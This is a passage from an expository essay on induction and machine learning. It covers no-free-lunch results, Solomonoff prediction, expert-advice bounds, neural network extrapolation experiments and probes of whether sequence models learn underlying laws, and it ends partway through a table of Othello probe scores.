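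Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers one algorithm must show that the true distribution of learning situations favours it, and that just as many distributions favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this counts all distributions equally, which repeats for distributions the assumption he had already made for learning situations. They also doubt that the universe has any objective distribution over learning situations, let alone a uniform one. I think "equal on average" is best read as a consequence of Wolpert's weights rather than a discovery about learning.

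A weaker result holds without any weights. For every rule that takes only data as input, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. If large, fast balls do topple the bottle, a learner that predicts "no" fails where one that predicts "yes" succeeds. So every such rule has an inductive bias, and that bias will be wrong in some situation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also report results by Gordon Belot (2021) about predicting endless sequences. For various standards of success, each computable method has an "evil twin", which does well only on sequences where the first method does badly. But each method also has a rival that succeeds on all the same sequences and on others too. So no method is best, but some are strictly better than others, which contradicts the claim that all are equivalent.

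### Guarantees that depend on a model class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms are not rules of this type, because they take both data and a model class as input. A model class is the set of functions the user is willing to consider. In Bayesian learning, the user supplies the class by choosing prior probabilities. The algorithm then needs no universal bias of its own, and we can ask whether it uses the given class well.

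Suppose the user assumes that whether the bottle falls depends on at most one property of the ball, its size or its speed. Six of the 16 functions satisfy this assumption, and only "the bottle never falls" fits the three observations. The learner can now predict that the bottle will not fall in the fourth case, when the ball is large and fast. This prediction is wrong if only large, fast balls topple the bottle, and the learner could not have detected the mistake from the three observations.

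A standard theorem shows what such a guarantee looks like. Let H be a finite model class that contains the true function, and let the learner choose any member of H that fits n independent examples. A function with an error rate above ε fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The probability that any of the bad functions in H fits them all is therefore at most |H|e^(−εn), where |H| is the number of functions in H. Setting this equal to δ gives the result that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

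error rate ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With 1,000 functions, 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the error rate is at most about 1%. This bound holds for any finite class that contains the true function, which is a reason to prefer functions that fit the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend cross-validation in a similar way.

The theorem is seriously limited for extrapolation because the error rate is an average over new cases from the training distribution, which excludes inputs outside its support. A class of straight lines would still determine the prediction for a throw at 6 metres per second, whether or not that prediction is correct, but the functions that a large neural network can represent are usually too varied to do so.

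The theorem also does not establish which class to choose. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that an algorithm can be justified relative to a model, though no model has an absolute justification.

John Norton's material theory of induction treats these assumptions as even more local. Norton holds that facts about the particular subject, rather than any universal rule, make an inductive inference good. A few samples of bismuth are enough to establish its melting point because samples of a chemical element generally melt at the same temperature, but a few samples of wax are not enough, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Norton rejects even Bayesian updating as a universal scheme, whereas Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept it as long as the user supplies the prior.

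On this view, Hume was wrong to look for one principle behind all inductions, because each needs some assumption but not necessarily the same one. However, the fact about chemical elements also came from induction, and so did whatever supported it. Samir Okasha finds this regress less troubling than a single enormous, untestable assumption about the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the regress remains a problem but agree that the local view better describes how scientists argue. A scientist who doubts the inference about bismuth can at least check whether the sample is pure.

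### Assuming only that the world is computable

One might instead choose a class so broad that it excludes almost nothing. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a scheme in 1964. It represents all observations as a sequence of 0s and 1s, and considers every computer program that could have produced them. The programs run on a universal machine U, one that can imitate any other computer. A program p with a length of ℓ(p) bits has the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight of a string x is

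M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs that make U print a string beginning with x, leaving out those that only add unneeded bits to a shorter program. M(x) is also the probability that U prints x first if a fair coin determines each bit of its program.

To predict the next bit after x, we compare M(x0) with M(x1), the weights of x followed by 0 and by 1. Suppose x is ten 0s and only two programs matter. One is 5 bits long and prints 0s forever, while the other is 12 bits long and switches to 1s after the tenth 0. The shorter program has a weight of 1/32 and the longer one 1/4,096, which quantifies the common preference for simple explanations. The probability of another 0 is therefore 128/129, or about 99.2%.

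The guarantee assumes that the sequence comes from some computable probability distribution μ. Let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ, and let ξ be the version of M whose probabilities add up to one. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives Solomonoff's result that the squared differences between the probabilities ξ and μ assign to the next bit have a finite expected total:

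total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ),

up to a constant that doesn't depend on the number of predictions. If K(μ) is 100 bits, the total is about 35 over an endless sequence. The predicted probability can then be wrong by 0.1 or more about 3,500 times on average, and must be closer than that at all other times.

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) consider the assumption of computability very weak, because every physical system we know of is computable. It also permits random processes whose probabilities are computable. They dismiss the equal weights of the no-free-lunch theorem as absurd for the real world, because structure is everywhere and assuming it has worked well. But Hume's charge of circularity applies to this appeal to past success, and they acknowledge that critics have raised the same charge against a similar argument.

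The bound also does not specify when the errors occur. A short program can print a million 1s and then switch to 0s, and Solomonoff's predictor will probably be badly wrong at the switch. Rathmanner and Hutter show that the probability it assigns to a 0 after n 1s is roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. It therefore assigns a higher probability to a change after 1,000,000 observations than after 982,093, because a shorter program can print 1,000,000, though both probabilities are tiny. This way of weighing temporary laws comes from the predictor's weights, not the observations.

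Nobody can run the full scheme, because M is not computable. An argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows why no computable predictor could do as well. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by repeatedly working out which next bit the predictor assigns a higher probability and writing down the other one. The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong, though a different algorithm could predict it perfectly because the sequence is computable.

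### Does the choice of machine bring grue back?

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that on a "gruesome" machine, a program that prints some 0s and then 1s can be shorter than one that prints only 0s, because the designer can make the switch a basic instruction. After ten 0s, a predictor based on this machine may expect a 1. Calling the machine unnatural doesn't help without an independent standard, because the usual machine looks equally contrived when described in the gruesome machine's language. Goodman made the same point about "green" and "grue".

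Defenders of Solomonoff reply that the choice of universal machine matters less as data accumulate. One universal machine can run another's programs after reading a fixed translation program. If that program is 1,000 bits long, changing machines adds at most 1,000 bits to K(μ), and so at most about 347 to the bound on total squared error. This increase stays the same however long the sequence becomes, so predictors based on different machines converge.

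Neth objects that this convergence holds for the ideal predictors, which nobody can compute. Computable approximations to them do not always converge. Neth therefore argues that defenders can't have both guaranteed agreement and a method that someone could use.

Goodman's problem returns for any record of fixed length, because someone can always design a machine on which the shortest program that fits the record breaks the earlier pattern at the next observation. The problem is milder here, though, because a learner who starts with such a machine still gives some weight to the ordinary continuation and, in a computable world, will make only a limited total error before recovering. The learner's next prediction may still be wrong.

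### Competing with the best expert

Prediction with expert advice is a different approach that makes no assumption about the world but offers a weaker guarantee. In each round, a learner receives forecasts from N "experts", which can be people, formulas or computer models. The learner makes its own forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and then sees whether the outcome is 0 or 1. The loss of each forecast is its distance from the outcome. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the expert with the lowest total.

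Copying whichever expert has the lowest loss so far can fail badly. Suppose one expert always forecasts 1, another always forecasts 0, and the learner copies the first whenever they are tied. If the outcomes alternate, starting with 0, the learner is wrong every time, while each expert is wrong only half the time.

Averaging avoids this. The learner gives each expert the weight e^(−ηL), where L is the expert's loss so far and η is a positive number that controls how quickly the learner reacts, and then forecasts the weighted average. The total weight can never fall below the weight of the best expert, yet it shrinks whenever the learner suffers a loss. The learner therefore can't lose much more than the best expert does. Over T rounds, the calculation gives

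regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A larger η reduces the first term and increases the second. The best choice is η = √(8 ln N / T), for which

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

For 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 34. It holds for every sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the learner's method.

This guarantee is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem because it limits the learner's loss only relative to the best expert's loss. If the best expert loses 100 points in 1,000 rounds, the learner loses at most about 134. If the best expert loses 900, the learner may lose about 934, and would have done much better by forecasting one half every time.

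### Schurz's answer to Hume

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz used results of this kind in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019). He calls his method meta-induction because it applies induction to the past success of prediction methods. He first argues mathematically, without assuming that nature is uniform, that a meta-inductive learner does at least about as well as the best method available to it in the long run. He then argues from experience that scientific induction has so far done better than alternatives such as fortune-telling, so a meta-inductive learner should favour it. Schurz argues that this isn't circular, because the first step justifies relying on past success without using induction. His argument belongs to a tradition that, according to Henderson, offers a weaker kind of justification, in which induction is a means to our goals even if we have no reason to think its conclusions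 true.

Hume's sceptic could accept the first step of Schurz's argument, that a method can do about as well as the best one available, and still not expect the next loaf of bread to nourish. If every method is about to start failing, even the best one will do badly. Schurz accepts this, and claims only that his method is optimal, not that it is reliable. Optimality is still a real advantage for someone who must choose some method.

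The guarantee also depends on the list of experts. Adding experts to a finite list raises the bound slowly. For 1,000 rounds, going from ten experts to a million raises it from 34 to only 83. But with infinitely many experts, the learner can't weight them all equally, and the bound is worse for those that start with less weight. Choosing the starting weights then raises much the same question as choosing a prior.

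Goodman's riddle is a problem for the second step. A method could match every prediction of science up to today and differ from tomorrow on. Its record would be as good as that of science, so past success would support both equally. Schurz could answer that nobody uses this method, and that meta-induction needs to consider only available methods. But his answer would then depend on which methods people happen to have used, much as Goodman's depended on which predicates they had used.

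The learner can adjust the weights on its models only after it sees the outcome of each round. Suppose ten world models agree about throws between 1 and 4 metres per second but disagree about a throw at 6, and a robot can make that throw only once. The models' records give no reason to prefer one to another, and the robot learns which was right only after it has thrown the ball.

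## What do neural networks predict outside the range of their data?

A neural network's prediction for a throw faster than any in its training data depends largely on how the network is built. A network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function called the activation function. The shape of that function strongly influences the shape of the prediction far from the data.

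### A parabola fitted between −3 and 3

A common activation function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. With one input x and one layer of m units, a ReLU network computes

f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over the units and training sets the values of aᵢ, wᵢ, bᵢ and c. Each unit bends the graph at a single point, x = −bᵢ/wᵢ. The graph is therefore a chain of straight segments with at most m bends, or breakpoints, and beyond the last breakpoint it continues in a straight line forever.

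Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted such networks to y = x² with examples between x = −3 and x = 3. At x = 3 the parabola has height 9 and slope 6, so a network that matches it there continues as 6x − 9. At x = 10 the line gives 51, but the true value is 100. The gap between them is

x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)²,

which is only 0.25 at x = 3.5 but 49 at x = 10. More data from the same range would not help. With the network fixed at twelve units, Rocha and colleagues raised the number of examples from 5 to 150, and the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of breakpoints in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra examples put the breakpoints in better places, but none of the examples lay beyond 3, where the line needed to bend.

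A dropped stone falls 4.9t² metres in t seconds. Suppose a ReLU network learns to predict the distance from the time, using drops of up to one second. If it matches the stone's distance and speed at one second, it continues at a constant 9.8 metres per second and predicts 14.7 metres after two seconds instead of 19.6.

### Straight lines in many dimensions

World models usually have many inputs, so there are many directions in which to leave the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that ReLU networks with two layers of weights become linear along every ray from the origin. Pick a direction v and consider inputs tv for larger and larger t. For any h > 0,

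[f(tv + hv) − f(tv)] / h → β_v as t → ∞,

and the difference from the limit is of order 1/t. The slope β_v depends on the training data and can differ from ray to ray.

The theorem assumes squared error and an idealisation called the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and takes infinitely small training steps. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples. A finite ReLU network's predictions must eventually follow a straight line as inputs move away from the data, but that alone doesn't show how far away this starts. In experiments with finite networks of various depths and widths, Xu and colleagues found that straight lines explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions just outside the data. *Extrapolation and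 Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) later extended the linear result to deeper networks.

A linear continuation is correct only if the true function is also linear along the ray, and even then the network has to learn the right slope. Xu and colleagues proved that it does, given enough data, if the support of the training data contains a connected region with a point in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant in training, or allowed only negative values of some inputs, errors on linear functions were much larger. Gravity is such a constant input in recordings made only on Earth.

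### Plateaus, powers and waves

A sigmoid unit levels off at 0 on one side and 1 on the other, so a network with a layer of sigmoid units before its output must level off too. The sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues fitted to the parabola flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. It overshot 9, the value at the edge of the training range, because its units reached their limits one by one as x moved outside that range.

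GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU that is common in transformers. Each GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other. The network that Rocha and colleagues trained had 34 units growing in one direction and 30 in the other, so its output grew on both sides. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, but the true value was 40,000.

Many modern networks also include layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard average and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that one such step anywhere in the network keeps its output within a fixed bound, however distant the input. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. Their main proof covers infinitely wide networks and the prediction averaged over random starting weights. They also trained ordinary networks on a sine wave,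 a straight line and a parabola. Outside the training data, the networks without normalisation continued the trend they had at its edge, while the normalised ones soon levelled off. Levelling off would protect a robot arm from an extreme command when its camera records an unusually bright pixel. But it also led to wrong predictions for the straight line, which plain ReLU networks continue well.

A network that can multiply its units' outputs together can extrapolate as a curve. Wu and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide network of this kind with degree N extrapolates along each ray as a polynomial of degree at most N. With degree 2 and suitable training examples, it recovers a quadratic function exactly. But a higher degree can make extrapolation worse. Xu and colleagues tested units that square their input and found that two-layer networks extrapolated a quadratic function well, while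 four-layer networks, which produce higher powers, did not.

Networks with periodic activation functions predict wave-like patterns outside the range of their data. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) introduced an activation function called Snake, which adds a squared sine wave to a straight line. A Snake network trained on a stretch of sin(x) continued it at the right frequency but a slightly wrong height. The paper also proves that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any well-behaved periodic function over an unlimited range. However, training may not find such a network. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) followed the same set-up and found that training often pushed the frequency as high as possible and missed the correct solution. When the frequency was adjustable, the networks failed to learn even the Snake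 function itself.

### Networks whose steps match an algorithm

Few interesting processes are linear overall, but many consist of steps that are nearly linear once the right nonlinear operation is in place. Xu and colleagues proposed that a network extrapolates well if its design supplies that operation and leaves only linear steps to learn. They call this linear algorithmic alignment, and their main example is finding the shortest route through a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges of various lengths. The Bellman-Ford algorithm does this by repeating the step

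d_k(u) = min over neighbours v of [d_(k−1)(v) + w(v, u)].

Here d_k(u) is the shortest distance from the start to node u using at most k edges, and w(v, u) is the length of the edge from v to u. Suppose u has two neighbours. One is 3 km from the start and 4 km from u, and the other is 5 km from the start and 1 km from u. The new distance to u is the smaller of 3 + 4 and 5 + 1, which is 6 km.

A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for each node and repeatedly updates it from the neighbours' lists, using a small network that all the nodes share. If the update takes the minimum over the neighbours, the small network only has to learn the sum of a neighbour's distance d and the edge length w, which is linear and so extends to distances outside the training data. Many graph networks add up the neighbours' contributions instead. The small network then has to approximate the minimum with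 a nonlinear function, and the approximation fails outside the training data. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the choice made less difference on graphs like the training ones, but the networks that took minimums were far more accurate on larger graphs and on edges of unfamiliar length. Errors still rose when the training graphs had very few or very many edges.

*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a guarantee. The training loss includes a penalty for every nonzero parameter. If a minimum-taking network gets close enough to the lowest possible loss on a few well-chosen small graphs, it must carry out K steps of Bellman-Ford on graphs of any size, with a proportionally small error. The penalty rules out solutions that use extra parameters to fit the same graphs and could fail on others.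 In the simplest case, the network has five parameters, and eight graphs with one or two edges are enough even without the penalty. But K steps find only routes with at most K edges, so a graph with longer routes needs more steps.

The nonlinear operation can also be part of the input. Xu and colleagues trained graph networks to predict the velocities of bodies that attract one another by gravity. Given masses, positions and velocities, the networks did badly at unfamiliar masses and distances. They did better when the input for each pair of bodies included

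m_v (x_v − x_u) / ‖x_v − x_u‖³,

where m_v is the mass of the attracting body and x_v and x_u are the two positions. The pull on body u is proportional to this quantity. It contains no information that the masses and positions lack, but the person who supplied it already knew the law of gravity.

Next-step prediction can sometimes do the same without that knowledge. The stone's distance is a quadratic function of time, but each step is linear in its current distance and speed. In a tenth of a second, its speed v rises by 0.98 metres per second and its distance by 0.1v + 0.049 metres. If a ReLU network learns this step exactly, a rollout will trace the parabola well past the end of the recordings, although no ReLU network can represent a whole parabola directly as a function of time. With air resistance proportional to v², the step is no longer linear, and the network would again extrapolate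 wrongly at high speeds.

### Two curves that agree up to π

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, tested how much the choice of inputs matters, using two curves that are almost identical on the training range. One is sin(x). The other is its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880.

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial differ by at most about 0.007. At x = 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is nearly 800.

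One network was trained on x itself and an identical one on the pair (sin x, cos x), and both were tested between π and 3π. A third model, a sparse regression, fitted a formula in powers of x with as few terms as possible. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the average size of the true curve.

| Method and inputs | Training curve | Error against sine | Error against polynomial |
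|---|---|---|---|
| Network, x | Sine | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| Network, x | Polynomial | 154.3% | 100.5% |
| Network, sin x and cos x | Sine | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Sparse regression, powers of x | Sine | Over 9,999% | 42.5% |
| Sparse regression, powers of x | Polynomial | Over 9,999% | 0.0% |

With x as its input, the network followed neither curve outside the training range. Its tanh units saturate, so its prediction levelled off whichever curve it was trained on. The same network followed the sine almost perfectly when its inputs were sin x and cos x, though its error inside the training range was 0.3% with either set of inputs. The regression on powers of x stayed much closer to the polynomial, even after training on the sine.

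The sine and cosine inputs work because they repeat. At x = 7, they have the same values as at x = 7 − 2π ≈ 0.72, which lies inside the training range. The test is easy because one of the inputs is already the answer. A related experiment with several periodic inputs is more informative because Aguilar and colleagues also supplied waves whose frequency was 10% too low. Outside the training range, the error was 0.258 with these waves, 0.008 with waves of the right frequency, and 0.554 with no waves. Inside the range, the wrong frequency gave a lower error than the right one (0.004 against 0.008), so a good fit there did not indicate accurate predictions outside it.

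The training data in the sine experiment had no noise, so a perfect observer could have told the two curves apart. Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit for noisy data. Let ε be the root-mean-square gap between two curves on the training range, σ the standard deviation of the noise and n the number of examples. Then no test can identify the right curve with a probability above Φ(√n ε / (2σ)) both when the first curve is right and when the second is, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0015. With 100 examples and noise of 0.1, the limit is about 53%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

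Neural networks can extrapolate poorly even with suitable inputs. Kepler's third law gives a planet's orbital period from the size of its orbit and the mass of its star, and it becomes linear when all three quantities are logarithms. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to real planets with orbits less than half the size of Earth's and tested them on planets further out. A linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8%. A neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 60.9%, because it could learn many functions besides linear ones and the one it learned was not linear.

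A model's earlier training on other data can also determine how it continues a curve. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, continued both curves as a sine, with errors of 8.9% and 9.5% relative to the sine. Its forecast was therefore nearly right for the first curve and completely wrong for the second.

### Slow waves and simple functions first

Any ordinary curve on an interval is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and networks trained by gradient descent usually fit the low-frequency waves before the high-frequency ones. This is called spectral bias, or the frequency principle. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes the standard demonstration, which Rahaman and colleagues published in 2019. They trained a network to fit a sum of ten waves of equal amplitude, with frequencies 5, 10 and so on up to 50, and it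 fitted the lower frequencies first. The order was the same when the amplitudes differed. *FreIE* (2025) reproduced the effect.

The neural tangent kernel partly explains why networks tend to fit low frequencies first. In the regime it describes, the error splits into independent components, each of which shrinks roughly like e^(−ηλt), where t is the number of training steps, η is the step size and λ depends on the component. For many networks, λ is smaller for higher-frequency components, so these take longer to fit. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) calculates that in one simple network, the highest frequency fitted grows as the fourth root of the number of steps, so doubling that frequency takes 16 times as many steps. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), researchers first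 proved this bias for very wide two-layer networks with evenly spread inputs, and later extended the proofs to uneven inputs.

Networks don't always learn slow waves before fast ones. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that they first learn along the principal modes of their data, the patterns that account for most of its variation. When the input features were centred on a particular frequency, networks learned waves near that frequency before slower ones. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that the ReLU activation function weakens the preference for slow waves, because its sharp corners help to represent functions that aren't smooth.

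Many researchers see spectral bias as part of a broader preference for simple functions. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) says this simplicity bias is present even before training, and cites experiments in which strengthening it improved performance on image tasks. But *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out a gap in the usual explanation of why networks generalise. Classical guarantees, such as the bound for finite model classes, cover learning from a simple class of functions, but not choosing a simple function from a huge class, which is what networks seem to do. The paper also cites evidence that the bias of ReLU networks suits images very well but tabular data less well.

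These preferences help most between training examples. They do much less to determine predictions outside the training range, because functions that nearly coincide on that range also have nearly the same frequencies there. For example, the sine and its Taylor polynomial vary equally slowly between −π and π.

Even between examples, the preferences may leave much about the predictions undetermined. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained 100 small ReLU networks, differing only in their random seed, to map 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. All the networks predicted well at these two inputs but disagreed between them, where every point is inside the convex hull of the data but outside its support. Adding a little noise to the training inputs, which spread the examples into the gap, made the predictions much more alike.

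### When unfamiliar images bring average answers

Katie Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different kind of continuation in networks with thousands of inputs. As images or texts became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a constant. The constant was close to the best answer that a network could give without looking at the input,

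c* = the c that minimises (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ),

where the yᵢ are the N correct outputs in the training data and L is the loss. With squared error, c* is the average of those outputs. For a classifier, it is the share of training examples in each class.

They found this trend on eight datasets, with shifts such as from photographs to sketches. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a small model to tell it apart from the training data. In networks that predicted both a value and its uncertainty, the uncertainty rose on unfamiliar inputs, so the networks were not simply producing smaller numbers. The exceptions to the trend included images altered to deceive the network.

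The proposed explanation has two parts. First, the signal from an unfamiliar input weakens from layer to layer until the constants that the units add dominate the output. This happens because training adapts the weights to the few patterns that familiar inputs produce inside the network, and unfamiliar inputs produce patterns that fit those weights poorly. Second, the constants together happen to give approximately c*. Measurements on networks trained to recognise digits and small photographs supported both parts, and a proof for a simplified ReLU network supports the first.

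This is compatible with the straight lines because the settings are different. Rocha and colleagues point out that unlimited growth appears in networks with few inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalisation. A classifier's probabilities can't exceed 1, and normalisation limits the values inside many larger networks. The inputs also become unfamiliar in different ways. Xu and colleagues moved outwards along a ray, which makes an input larger without changing its pattern. A sketch has a new pattern, but its pixel values stay within the same fixed range as a photograph's. One ReLU network could give nearly the average answer for a strange pattern, and its output could still grow in a straight line if someone multiplied that pattern by ever larger numbers.

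A network's predictions can level off without returning to the average. The sigmoid network's plateaus were near 20 and 23, while the average of x² between −3 and 3 is 3.

Whether a constant answer is safe depends on what the network predicts. Katie Kang and colleagues trained one to predict the reward for each possible label of an image, with +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common labels, the average reward for choosing any one label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As images became less like the training data, the predicted rewards moved towards these averages, so the system declined more often. An ordinary classifier, which had not learned to decline, kept choosing labels. Rocha and colleagues consider a constant answer more dangerous in one respect than an absurdly large one, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion.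 A world model that predicted average motion for every strange scene would be hard to catch for the same reason, though the experiments did not include world models.

### Can networks extrapolate at all?

A neural network returns an output for every input it accepts, and outside the range of its training data that output is right when the function it learned still matches the world. The claim by some critics that networks can't extrapolate at all is therefore too strong. Müller and colleagues call extrapolation typically unreliable and advise widening the training data to avoid it. But Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on the absolute value |x|, on both sides of zero, extrapolates with almost no error. The function consists of two straight lines, and the training data included part of each.

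To extrapolate correctly, a network must be able to represent the true function, and the training examples must determine which of the functions the network can represent is the true one. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but after training on three teeth it will not produce the other 47.

Rocha and colleagues also argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. This is convincing if the model must be exactly right at any distance from the training data, but too strict if it only needs to be useful, since the straight line that continues the parabola is only 2% too low at x = 3.5.

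No activation function or set of inputs would be right in every world, for the reason behind the no-free-lunch theorem. But a designer can sometimes test the choice by holding back examples from just beyond the training range. Aguilar and colleagues used this method to choose between waves, two sets of powers, and plain x as inputs for learning a sine. It selected waves in all 300 trials, while cross-validation inside the training range selected them in 81% and powers in the rest. However, the method needs some data from outside the training range, and it can't detect a change that begins beyond that data.

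## Does accurate sequence prediction mean that a model has found the law?

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Astronomers could then predict where a planet would be, but not how far Jupiter would pull a passing comet off course. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation implies Kepler's ellipses and also accounts for the comet's deflection. A transformer trained on recorded orbits might learn something like Kepler's rule, something like Newton's law, or neither. In each case it could predict ordinary orbits almost perfectly, so that accuracy can't show which it has learned. Researchers have therefore looked at how trained networks learn new tasks, and at the numbers inside them.

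### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. They recorded the positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, the kind of discrete symbol that transformers usually read. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

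On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation in a quantity. Even 100 steps ahead, the mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that if the network had learned to work from this state, it should also generalise in terms of it when learning something new. They called their test for this an inductive bias probe.

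### How the inductive bias probe works

The probe is easiest to follow in a simpler world that they also tested. A counter moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1, and each move is left, right or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. After a network has learned to predict the next legal move, the probe has four steps:

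1. Assign a label, 0 or 1, to each of the five positions at random.
2. Take 100 sequences, give each the label of the position where it ends, and fine-tune the network on them, which means continuing its training on this new task.
3. Use the fine-tuned network to label other sequences.
4. Return to the original network and repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Let m_D(x) be the label that the network gives to sequence x after fine-tuning on the small dataset D. The probe compares pairs of sequences, x and x′, and calculates two scores:

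same-state score = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)], for pairs that lead to the same state,

different-state score = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)], for pairs that lead to different states.

Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The rescaling matters for the different-state score, because two positions with random labels agree half the time even for an ideal learner. Neither score is enough alone. For example, a network that labels every sequence 0 has a perfect same-state score but distinguishes no states.

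Orbits need a different version of the test because their states are continuous. The new tasks were 100 random linear functions of the Newtonian state. Vafa and colleagues compared the fine-tuned transformer with an "oracle", a simple learner that received the true state as its input. If the transformer generalised in terms of the state, it should have made similar predictions for any two orbits that had similar predictions from the oracle. Instead, it often made different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state, and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

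### Five formulas for one force

A more direct test used the force between a planet and its star, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 1% of the forces along the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers.

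Vafa and colleagues did this for five samples and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five didn't contain the distance. The search could find the law, though. When they applied it to a learner that averaged the forces from the two known cases with the most similar states, it returned Newton's formula for every sample.

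Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but their procedure doesn't support so strong a claim. Each sample consisted of 1,000 points drawn at random from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, which computed the same function throughout. The formula changed from sample to sample, which suggests that no short formula fitted that function well and that the search for a formula returned a different poor fit each time. The function was still clearly not Newton's law.

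A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so it could not have been worked out from the positions, which arguably made the test unfair. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which is enough to fix the product of the masses. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals the masses. Symbolic regression then gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

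They ran a small trial with three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received the positions in a solar system and ten force values, with no hint that these were forces, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. The models' training data certainly covered Newton's law, so the trial tested whether they could recognise when to apply it rather than whether they could discover it.

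### Boards with the same legal moves

In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board and turn over each other's discs. A record of the game lists only the square of each move, so a network has to work out from the whole sequence which discs are black and which are white. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on 20 million games. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time.

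The table compares it with an LSTM, an older design that updates a running summary after each token. "From scratch" means the network started the probe's small tasks with random weights, without having learned to predict moves.

| Network | Line: same state | Line: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, from scratch | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
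| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, from scratch | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

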